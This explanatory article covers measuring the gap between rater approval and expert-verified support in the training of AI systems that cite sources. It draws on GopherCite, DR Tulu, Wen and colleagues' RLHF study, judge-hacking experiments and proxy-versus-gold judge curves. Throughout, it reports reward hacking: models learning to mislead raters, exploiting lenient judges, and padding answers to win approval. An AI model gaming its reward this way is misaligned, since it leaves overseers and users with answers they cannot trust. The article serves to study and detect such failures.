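# Measuring the gap between rater approval and expert-verified support during training

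## How AI answers with citations are rated and trained

Many AI systems answer a question by searching for documents, writing a reply and citing sources for its claims. Readers can use the citations to check the answer. Citations also help during training, when developers reward these systems for answers that a rater approves, because a rater who can see the source can judge faster than one who has to look everything up. A rater is a person or model whose judgments supply the training signal or imitate it, usually with limited time or access to the sources. Approval means that the rater judges an answer to be good, correct or well supported.

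An answer is supported when the cited evidence, read in its context, justifies the claim. If rater approval rises during training, the evidence may have improved, or it may only look better to someone in a hurry. The approval-support gap is the share of answers that raters approve minus the share that are supported according to gold labels. A gold label is the most reliable verdict available on an answer, and it comes from experts with time and sources, an answer key or a deterministic test.

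### One answer through the training loop

DeepMind's GopherCite is old by the standards of the field, but its developers documented nearly every step of its training. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

The loop starts with a question, such as where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated. Software passes the question unchanged to Google Search and gives the model long extracts from the pages it returns. The model writes a short claim (western Asia), then the title of a page, then a passage quoted from that page. Because the claim comes first, the model picks a quotation to go with a claim it has already written. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects the reason behind the claim.

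Next, a paid rater compares two candidate answers to the same question, marks each one as plausible or not and as supported or not, and says which of the two is better. The team trained a reward model on 33,242 such pairs. A reward model is a second model, in this case a smaller one, that gives any answer a numerical score *r*. In the standard form of the method, the scores of answers A and B predict the rater's choice:

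P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether raters had marked an answer as both supported and plausible.

During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody needs to read the answers at this stage. Menick and colleagues completed the whole cycle, including new ratings of newer models' answers, four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that call for an explanation.

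Optimization of this kind can collapse a model into repeating one high-scoring type of answer. To hold it back, developers often add a penalty for distance from the starting model, and they measure the distance as KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model, then for a question *x*

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) · log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. The value is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the starting model picks each of them half the time. A trained model that picks the first one 90% of the time lies at a distance of about 0.37, and one that picks it 99% of the time lies at about 0.64 (with natural logarithms). Training then maximizes the expected reward minus some multiple of this distance. A small multiple lets the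 model travel far in search of reward.

Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far optimization has moved a model from its starting point. They plot the model's scores against this distance to see how quality changes as optimization continues, including the point where more optimization starts to do harm. KL divergence measures only distance, so a model that has learned to quote better evidence could be as far from the start as one that has learned to quote more impressive evidence.

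### What GopherCite asked its raters

The instructions defined support by whether the evidence convinced the rater, requiring it to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters were told not to mark an answer as supported if they already knew it was false, if they needed more information to be convinced, or if the evidence was irrelevant to the question or the answer.

These are sensible instructions, and the team kept only raters who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on 85% of a test set. But the wording makes support depend on whether the rater is convinced. A quotation can convince a rater because it proves the claim, or because it sounds authoritative and the rater sees no reason to doubt it. Training on the rater's verdict rewards both kinds of answer equally.

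The second case was harder to catch because raters saw only the page title and the quoted passage, not the web address. The team wanted them to assess the evidence in isolation, and gave the reward model the same limited input to match. A passage whose meaning changes when read with the next paragraph would therefore get past both the raters and the reward model.

Menick and colleagues reported results on 121 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations from Reddit. Raters marked 36.4% of first-try answers as supported and plausible before reinforcement learning and 46.3% after it. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The study relied on raters because no answer key existed for this task, so the results measure approval and don't show whether the evidence got better or just more convincing.

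### Existence, accuracy, support and truth

The term "good citation" conflates four properties. The citation exists if it points to a real document. The quotation is accurate if the document contains the quoted words. The source supports the claim if the passage, read in context, justifies what the answer asserts. The claim is true if it matches the facts, regardless of what the source contains.

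Raters correctly marked one GopherCite answer as plausible but unsupported. Asked on which day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", the model answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted four lines of the lyrics. The lines were genuine and came from a real page. They mention a defeat of New Zealand and the pubs running dry, but they don't give a date.

Whether a quotation supports an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, the model correctly answered Castleford, but its quotation mentioned only the team, not the county or the river. Raters marked the answer unsupported. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer supported. Menick and colleagues present this as a supported but false claim. On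 a strict reading, the quotation does not support the claim either, since reporting a slogan is different from asserting that it is true. An answer that repeats a wrong date from a reference work is a clearer example, because the quotation fully supports it.

Raters can approve far more answers than are true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, raters marked 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible. A separate evaluation, in which raters could consult suggested correct and incorrect answers, found 22.4% truthful. The questions are adversarial, so these figures do not carry over to ordinary use. Menick and colleagues also attribute the gap partly to the task, which requires a quotation to support each answer, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

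Some of the four properties are much easier for a developer to secure than others. Software can check that a cited document exists and ensure that quotations from it are accurate. When GopherCite wrote a quotation, for example, the program allowed only word sequences that occur in the retrieved page. Deciding whether the page supports a claim takes judgment, and finding out whether the claim is true may take research beyond that page. Training signals tend to be most reliable for the document's existence and the quotation's accuracy.

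### The citation reward of DR Tulu

In more recent systems, a language model often does the rating. DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, is a "deep research" system, meaning it searches repeatedly and then writes a long report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2026) trained it mainly on rubrics, which are checklists that a model writes for each question, and added an auxiliary reward for citations.

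The citation reward works claim by claim. Software splits the report into claims and collects the snippets of text that each claim cites. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, acts as judge and gives each claim a support score *s* of 1 (full support), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). It also gives a relevance score *p* of 1 or 0, depending on whether the snippets bear on the claim. The two combine as

*f* = 2*sp* / (*s* + *p*)

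with *f* = 0 when both scores are 0. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needed one; if it did, *f* is 0, and otherwise 1. With F as the average of *f* over all claims, and E as the share of citation labels that match a snippet the system really retrieved, the reward is

citation reward = 0.6 F + 0.4 E

The formula gives two thirds of a point to a relevant citation that partially supports its claim. A report in which every claim has only partial support, but every citation label is genuine, therefore scores 0.8 out of 1. If none of the claims has any support, the report still scores 0.4 for its genuine labels. The formula does not measure whether claims are true, although the rubrics, which draw on retrieved documents, may penalize some false statements.

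Scores depend heavily on what the judge counts as "full support". *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this reward for its own system and prints the judge's instructions. Full support requires that "most information" in the statement comes from the snippet, and that the two are almost identical. Partial support requires backing for more than half of the statement, even if a small portion contradicts the snippet. Under that rule, a sentence with one wrong figure could earn half marks, and a lenient judge might give it full marks. An expert checking a medical or legal claim would probably fail it. *DEEPRUBRIC* also rewards reports for spreading their citations evenly and for using up to six distinct ones, which makes a report look well sourced but doesn't test whether any given source backs its claim.

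Even a model judge takes a lot of time at this scale. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650 of 4,000 because it had levelled off and the many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. They switched it on again at step 3,350, after citation performance had dropped, so the model trained without it for about two thirds of the run.

On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised the system's citation precision from 65.3 to 90.5 and its citation recall from 51.6 to 71.6. A different model from the training judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded these citations, so the gain is not just an artifact of the judge used in training. However, the grader was still a model, and experts reading the same sources may or may not agree with it.

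### Three rewards, and the price of the best one

GopherCite and DR Tulu both train on a substitute for what their developers want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described above for GopherCite.) The first, R\*, is the true goal, such as the correctness of an answer, which experts typically assess without a time limit. R^human is the verdict that developers collect in practice from individual people with limited time. R^train is an automatic score that imitates this verdict, and the only one of the three that training optimizes directly.

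The proxy judge is the model or rule that produces R^train. GopherCite used its reward model as the proxy judge. DR Tulu used a general-purpose model with written instructions, and collected no human verdicts on the answers during the run. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores better on the training reward but does no better, or does worse, at the true goal.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between flaws found only in R^train and flaws it shares with human raters. If a model exploits the first kind, for example by writing barely readable text that an automatic formula scores highly, people notice and reject the output. But R^train is learned from human judgments, so it shares their weaknesses, such as a preference for confident or long answers. A model that exploits those weaknesses also raises R^human, because the raters approve of its answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval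 rose after training while correctness barely changed.

Training on R\* directly would remove the difficulty, but there are too many citations for experts to check. DR Tulu's training run had 4,000 steps, each using 32 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of about 1.02 million answers. The finished system's reports had about 36 citations each on the scientific benchmark. If reports during training had as many, and an expert needed just two minutes per citation, checking them all would take some 1.2 million hours, or roughly 600 working years. The run lasted 70 days, an average of 25 minutes per step, and each step's answers must be scored before the model can be updated. Zhu and colleagues' much shorter run still produced 71,680 answers.

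Experts can, however, label a sample of answers. Developers can save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at several points in training and have each one answer the same held-out questions, which they never use for training. Experts can feasibly label a few hundred answers per checkpoint, and raters can judge the same answers under their usual limits of time and access.

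## The arithmetic of approval, support and persuasion

Once experts and raters have judged the same answers, three shares describe the result. Let *s* be the share of answers that are supported, *t* the share of supported answers that raters approve (the true positive rate), and *f* the share of unsupported answers that raters approve (the false positive rate). These letters replace the ones in DR Tulu's reward formula. Approval, *A*, adds up the approved answers of both sorts:

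A = s·t + (1 − s)·f

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are supported, and raters approve 80% of the supported answers and 40% of the unsupported ones. They approve 400 + 200 = 600 answers, so the overall approval rate, *A*, is 0.60, and a third of the approved answers are unsupported. If *A* changes, a developer who tracks only *A* cannot tell whether the change came from the share of answers that are supported, the approval rate for supported answers, or the approval rate for unsupported ones.

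### A gap of zero can hide large errors

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives the approval-support gap:

A − s = (1 − s)·f − s·(1 − t)

The first term counts unsupported answers that raters approve, and the second counts supported answers that they reject. These errors have opposite effects on the gap, so they can cancel. If half the answers are supported, *t* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.40, then approval is 0.50 and the gap is zero, even though raters misjudge 40% of the answers.

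A gap can also start negative and pass through zero before becoming positive. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer and judged every training attempt twice, once with the model judge that supplied the reward and once with fixed rules that check whether the task was done. With a judge called CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate began 7.4 points below the rules' pass rate and ended 17.7 points above it after 75 training steps. The two rates matched at some point in between, and a developer who compared them only then would have seen no gap. The pass rate of another judge, OS-Themis, stayed well below the rules' pass rate throughout. That doesn't make OS-Themis safe, because a strict judge can reject many good attempts and still pass bad ones.

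In extreme cases, *A* and *s* alone are enough to show that *f* has risen. Since *t* must lie between 0 and 1, *f* must be at least (A − s)/(1 − s) and at most A/(1 − s). Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a larger model as judge. The judge had no answer key and did not change during training. On 200 held-out problems, the share of correct answers fell from 0.33 to 0.25 over 150 steps, while the share the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91. If we treat correctness as support, *f* was at most 0.85 at the start and at least 0.88 at the end, so it must have risen whatever happened to *t*. The bounds are rarely this tight, so developers normally need both the rater's and the expert's verdicts on each answer.

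### Splitting a rise in approval

When a product of two numbers changes, the change equals the change in each number times the average of the other. Applying this to *s·t* and to (1 − *s*)·*f* and adding the results gives

ΔA = Δs·(t̄ − f̄) + s̄·Δt + (1 − s̄)·Δf

where Δ is the change from the earlier checkpoint to the later one and a bar marks the average of the two. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists use a version of it to study wage gaps.

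The first part comes from better support. The second comes from raters accepting good answers more readily, which can be a real benefit. For example, a model that learns to quote only the sentence that proves its claim, instead of the whole paragraph, makes good evidence easier to recognize. The third comes from raters accepting bad answers more readily.

Here is an invented example with a small improvement in support and a large rise in false approvals:

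| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers (*s*) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Approval of supported answers (*t*) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Approval of unsupported answers (*f*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Approval overall (*A*) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Approval-support gap | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Unsupported share of approved answers | 33% | 39% |

Better support contributes 0.02 × 0.325, or about 0.7 points of the 13-point rise. Another 0.51 × 0.05, or about 2.6 points, comes from raters approving good answers more often, and 0.49 × 0.20, or 9.8 points, comes from raters approving bad answers more often. (The parts add up to 13 before rounding.) Bad answers therefore account for about three quarters of the rise, and a reader who relies on approved answers is worse off than before.

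Using averages as weights is a convention. If the earlier checkpoint's values were the weights instead, the three parts would sum to 13.3 points, leaving a remainder of −0.3 that cannot be attributed to any single cause. The remainder is trivial here, but it grows when all three shares change a lot.

A simpler method subtracts the rise in support from the rise in approval. In the example it gives 11 points, while the changes in *t* and *f* together account for about 12.4. The subtraction understates the effect because it assumes each additional point of support adds a full point of approval, when with raters this unreliable it adds only about a third of a point.

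That makes the subtraction a useful lower bound whenever support has risen. Under CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rules' pass rate by 5.1, so at least 25 points came from the judge accepting attempts more readily, good or bad. With Wan and colleagues' own judge, the corresponding figure is 4.2 points. But some of the unconfirmed rise may reflect mistakes in the rules. On a separate collection of attempts, a person reviewed 71 cases where a model judge and the rules disagreed, and agreed with the judge in 48.

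The approval formula can also run backwards. If *t* and *f* are known, then

s = (A − f)/(t − f)

and developers can estimate support from approval alone. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to estimate both rates from a small gold-labelled set and use them to convert a threshold for the true rate into one for the judged rate. Planted items with known faults can supply *f* for the same purpose. But the rates have to be current. A developer who measured 0.80 and 0.40 at the earlier checkpoint and reused them at the later one would estimate support at 82.5%, when it is really 52%.

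### What the difference between t and f does to training

Statisticians call the multiplier on better support, *t* − *f*, Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives its role in GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The expected reward in that derivation has the same form as approval above, but is written in terms of the share of bad answers. If the index is positive, training shrinks that share, and errors in the reward slow learning without changing where it ends. At zero the share does not move systematically, and below zero bad answers come to dominate. In an experiment that added artificial errors to the reward for Python programming tasks, performance improved when the index was positive and deteriorated when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

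*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found a fairly mild effect. The trained model's best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of good programs failed and 5% of bad ones passed, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. Each setting had only one random seed.

On this theory the worked example looks harmless, because the index stays positive as it falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but Wang's experiment gives reason for doubt. Before training, the judge accepted 80% of correct answers and 26.5% of incorrect ones at the chosen threshold, for an index of 0.535, and accuracy on held-out problems still fell. Between steps 101 and 150, the judge accepted 86% of the incorrect answers produced in training at the same threshold, so the index could not have been above 0.14 even if the judge had accepted every correct answer.

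Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift during training. Errors imposed at random give a model nothing to exploit, because no style of bad answer does better than another. Real raters, however, make more mistakes on some kinds of answer. Suppose they approve 80% of supported answers, 30% of plain unsupported answers and 90% of polished unsupported ones. If one in six unsupported answers is polished, *f* is 0.40 and the index is positive. Training will still favor the polished unsupported answers, because they earn the highest reward. Once half of the unsupported answers are polished, *f* is 0.60, even though no rater has changed their standards.

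### Lenient raters and raters who cannot tell

Both *t* and *f* rise when raters become more lenient. To check whether raters have also become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, researchers use signal detection theory. The theory supposes that each answer gives a rater some impression of how well supported it is, and that the rater approves when the impression is strong enough. Supported answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard estimates, which in the notation used here are

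d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½·[z(t) + z(f)]

The function *z* turns a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A lower *c* means a more lenient rater.

In the worked example, *d′* falls from about 1.10 to 0.78 and *c* from −0.29 to −0.64, so raters have become more lenient and less able to tell supported answers from unsupported ones. If they had only become more lenient, enough to approve 85% of supported answers, they would have approved about 48% of unsupported ones. Approval of unsupported answers instead rose to 60%, and the additional 12 points reflect lost sensitivity.

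Stricter instructions can correct leniency, but they do little for raters who can't tell good answers from bad ones. Those raters will reject more bad answers only by rejecting more good ones too. They need more time, better access to the sources or more expertise.

Rater accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, mixes the two problems and also depends on how many of the sampled answers are supported. In the example, it falls from 70% to 63%. But if 90% of the answers were supported, raters with the later checkpoint's rates would be right about 80% of the time, simply because they approve most answers and most would be supported.

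Presentation alone can make the criterion stricter or more lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one requirement. The researchers held the recommendation and the customer reviews fixed and varied the account of how the assistant had checked its choice, from no account to a detailed walkthrough. For the faulty recommendations, the walkthrough included a false claim that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

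The models caught nearly every error under all conditions, from 99.3% without an account to 100% with the most detailed one. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%, so *t* fell from 42% to 4%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false rejections but did not eliminate them. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while two of Anthropic's frontier models showed almost no change. The models could always see a review that exposed the error, so the experiment has little bearing on raters who see a misleading extract and can't look further.

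The estimates of *d′* and *c* assume that impressions of supported and unsupported answers are equally spread out, which is often false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) cites a typical ratio of about 0.80 between the two spreads in studies of human memory. If the spread for unsupported answers were 0.80 times that for supported answers, merely loosening the raters' threshold to raise *f* from 0.40 to 0.60 would lower the estimate of *d′* from 1.10 to 0.99. The fall in the example is about three times as large, so unequal spreads of this size would not fully explain it, but they might explain a small fall. Researchers can estimate the spreads if raters report how confident they are, because each confidence level gives another pair of rates. Wen and colleagues collected five levels, although their payment scheme discouraged the middle one.

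A deeper problem with treating *c* as a measure of the raters is that it also depends on the answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* points out that in human experiments the stimulus stays the same when the criterion moves. During training the answers change as well, and in the example with polished answers *c* falls although the raters treat each kind of answer exactly as before. To find out whether the raters or the answers changed, researchers can mix answers from both checkpoints and have the same raters judge them at the same time, without knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. Wen and colleagues also hid from their raters which model had produced each answer.

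Comparing verdicts collected months apart is riskier, even with a model as judge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judge checked 31,980 citations, and its behavior changed twice although the mix of citations did not. In one stretch it confirmed fewer citations, which could easily have been mistaken for a rise in fabrication by the models under study. In a small check against human labels, the judge was right on 86% of 71 early citations and 73% of 30 from the stretch with fewer confirmations, but the samples were too small to establish a difference. If the judge supplying the gold labels drifted, it would distort *s*, *t* and *f*.

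### When the failures belong to different questions

The split treats unsupported answers at the two checkpoints as comparable, but they may be answers to different questions. Suppose that 500 questions have sources that are easy to check and 500 have sources that are hard to check. Raters approve 20% of unsupported answers in the easy-to-check group and 60% in the hard-to-check group. At the earlier checkpoint, the model gives 250 unsupported answers in each group, so raters approve 50 + 150 = 200 of 500, and *f* is 0.40. Training then fixes 200 of the unsupported answers in the easy-to-check group and changes nothing else. Raters now approve 10 + 150 = 160 of 300, and *f* is 0.53.

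No bad answer has become more convincing, and raters approve 40 fewer bad answers than before. The formula still attributes about 5 points of approval to raters accepting bad answers more readily. The arithmetic is correct, but it can't distinguish persuasion from a change in which questions the model answers badly.

Raters' mistakes depend on the question, at least for model judges. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured how strongly errors cluster by question and found 0.53 for false rejections and 0.22 for false acceptances. False rejections clustered more strongly in all 36 combinations of judge, model and dataset. A changing mix of questions may therefore shift *t* more than *f*.

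Using the same questions at both checkpoints makes *A* and *s* comparable, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, since the example above already uses the same 1,000 questions. The method of drawing answers must also stay the same. After 50 steps of Wang's experiment, accuracy on the same 200 problems had risen by 13 points when the model sampled its answers at random, but by only 0.4 points when it gave its most likely answer. Training had made the model more consistent without detectably improving its best answers. Raters who see a question twice may also remember what they learned the first time, so Wen and colleagues showed each rater a question only once.

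A stricter comparison keeps only questions the model fails at both checkpoints. Wen and colleagues calculated their false positive rate this way. In the example, this leaves 300 questions, and *f* is 0.53 at both checkpoints, so the spurious rise disappears. But 0.53 overestimates *f* for the earlier checkpoint as a whole, because persistent failures come mostly from the hard questions. The method also drops every question the model used to answer well and now answers badly. If those new failures are unusually persuasive, the comparison will miss the worst effects of training.

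How similar two failures are also depends on the task. Wen and colleagues' reading test had only two possible answers, so a model that failed the same question twice had chosen the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument could differ. On an open question, two unsupported answers may make quite different claims, one of them harder to refute.

Wen and colleagues built their sample mostly from such matched questions. For 200 questions, the models before and after training were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. For another 50, only one model was right. To estimate correctness and approval for the full set, the team weighted each group by how common it was in that set. This removes the bias from choosing so many matched questions, but the estimate relies on 50 questions to represent every case in which training changed whether the model was right.

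The tightest control is to write the same content in two styles and compare how often raters approve each version, as Chen and colleagues did with their accounts of checking. If an expert confirms that the rewriting left the support unchanged, any difference beyond chance must come from presentation. But researchers choose the styles (Chen and colleagues generated theirs from templates), and a model in training may find one that nobody thought to test. It may also learn to pick quotations that mislead out of context, which a comparison that holds the quotation fixed would miss.

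## Training runs scored by a cheap judge and a better judge

Experts can label answers at a handful of checkpoints, but not at every step of a training run. To track the whole run, researchers use a gold judge, which is a stronger model or a stricter test that scores the same answers as the proxy judge but is not used to compute the reward. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the model has probably begun to exploit the proxy judge. How probable this is depends on how closely the gold judge agrees with experts.

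### A gold score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to make many measurements, and human labels were too expensive. They instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one that this gold model scored higher as the better answer, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for the score of one small model and recorded the gold model's scores for the same answers.

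They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model stays unchanged, writes *n* answers, and the proxy judge picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the starting model is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, the fitted curves are

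best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the peak lies at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 answers before testing its prediction for 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

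A growing gap between the two scores does not by itself require the model to exploit anything. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck. For each additional point of proxy score, the true score rises on average by

Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)]

which is half a point if the two variances are equal. The gap keeps growing, but the true score never falls. Since the gold score did fall, ordinary noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

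Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage, but a penalty on KL divergence did not. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have, and did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* does for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

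The 2022 formulas do not specify how a safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in true score:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy judge, σ the spread of true scores, and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the bound, and it risks the decline shown in the 2022 curves. Because of the logarithm, adding data also helps slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7 units, and if the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons increase the gain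 by only about 40%.

To test how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. A plain logarithm did almost as well in many settings and slightly better in some, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The tests used best-of-*n* and reweighting of answers from an unchanged model, but no reinforcement learning. The main implication for developers is that no single KL limit suits every run, because a proxy judge trained on less data supports less optimization.

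### Two judges every 20 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with a checklist of weighted criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the proxy judge, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met.

Every 20 steps, the model answered questions from outside the training set, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to score every training answer. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. The scientific test used 368 held-out questions from ResearchQA.

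The team tracked the gold score and the proxy score minus the gold score. They also tracked overclaim, their term for the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, and the reward on the training questions under the full checklist.

On HealthBench-Hard, both scores of the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46%.

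The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random part of each checklist from the reward and draws a new selection at every step. At each step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. This is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", from raising the reward at every step. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter runs that used full checklists with those that dropped about half the criteria. All figures are percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the highest gold score.

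| | Medical, full checklist | Medical, half dropped | Science, full checklist | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score in the run | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Gold score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy score minus gold score | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Reward on training questions | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

The runs have nearly the same training reward. On the medical questions, the full checklist has a higher reward but a lower gold score. The runs' highest gold scores are also close, so the difference in gold score arose mostly after the peak. It persisted when Yang and colleagues extended these runs to two full passes through the training data.

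At step 600 of the medical run with full checklists, the proxy judge accepted 87.7% of individual criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%. Of all the criteria, 41.5% were accepted only by the proxy judge and 2.5% only by the gold judge. If the gold judge's verdicts are correct, these figures imply that the proxy judge approved about 95% of the criteria that were met and 81% of those that were not, so *t* − *f*, in the notation used above, was only 0.14.

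Dropping half the criteria reduced overclaim at that step by 3.6 points, but *f* only fell from 81% to 79%. By the same split as before, about four fifths of the reduction (about two thirds on the scientific questions) came from answers meeting more criteria, which left the proxy judge fewer chances to err. The treatment mainly improved the answers, and the judge remained lenient.

The medical results are less certain than the scientific ones. The medical score fell only about three points from its peak, and some decline is expected because the peak is the highest of 30 noisy measurements. The fall of more than 20 points on ResearchQA is much harder to attribute to chance. Every setting had only one run except the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, which had two. There, dropping half the criteria raised the late gold score from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run and left it at 23.1% in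 the other.

### Why a fixed bias cannot separate the curves

A stronger model can be too strict or too lenient, so Yang and colleagues interpret the direction in which the two curves move, not the size of the gap between them. If each judge's score equals the true quality plus a bias that stays constant throughout training, both scores change by exactly as much as the quality does between any two checkpoints, so one score cannot fall while the other rises.

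The argument also holds for a judge with constant error rates. As long as *t* is larger than *f*, its score under the approval formula rises and falls with *s*, here the share of criteria that the answers meet. The gap between this judge and a perfect one can still change. With *t* fixed at 0.95 and *f* at 0.50, a drop in *s* from 50% to 30% widens the gap from 22.5 to 33.5 points, but the judge's own score also falls, from 72.5% to 63.5%. Only scores that move in opposite directions imply that at least one judge's error rates have changed.

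A gap between the two judges' score curves doesn't show which judge's errors have changed. Answers might grow longer during training while their quality stays the same. If the cheap judge scores long answers higher and the gold judge scores them lower, the curves will separate just as they do under reward hacking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out that the gold judge's errors change as the model trains.

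They therefore looked at the answers and found that, late in the runs with full checklists, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the scientific questions hit the length limit. Dropping criteria helped most where the checklist asked for substance, such as comparisons and limitations. These findings make a real decline likely, at least on ResearchQA, but the study has no expert verdicts to confirm it.

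Extra screenshots can cause errors of this sort. Wan and colleagues tested CUAJudge, one of the computer-use judges described earlier, on 123 attempts whose success could be determined from a single screenshot. They always showed the judge that screenshot and added varying numbers of others from the same attempt. As they added more, the share of the judge's approvals that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding blank or noisy images of the same size did not have this effect. A model could therefore gain undeserved approval by learning to take more steps, and a gold judge may have the same weakness.

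### Why the change in a gap matters more than its level

Wan and colleagues used fixed rules as the gold judge in their training runs. Length and tone do not affect the rules' verdicts, but the human review of disputed attempts showed that the rules make mistakes. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three groups of tasks. The gap is the pass rate under the judge that supplied the reward minus the pass rate under the rules, in percentage points. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

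| Judge that supplied the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

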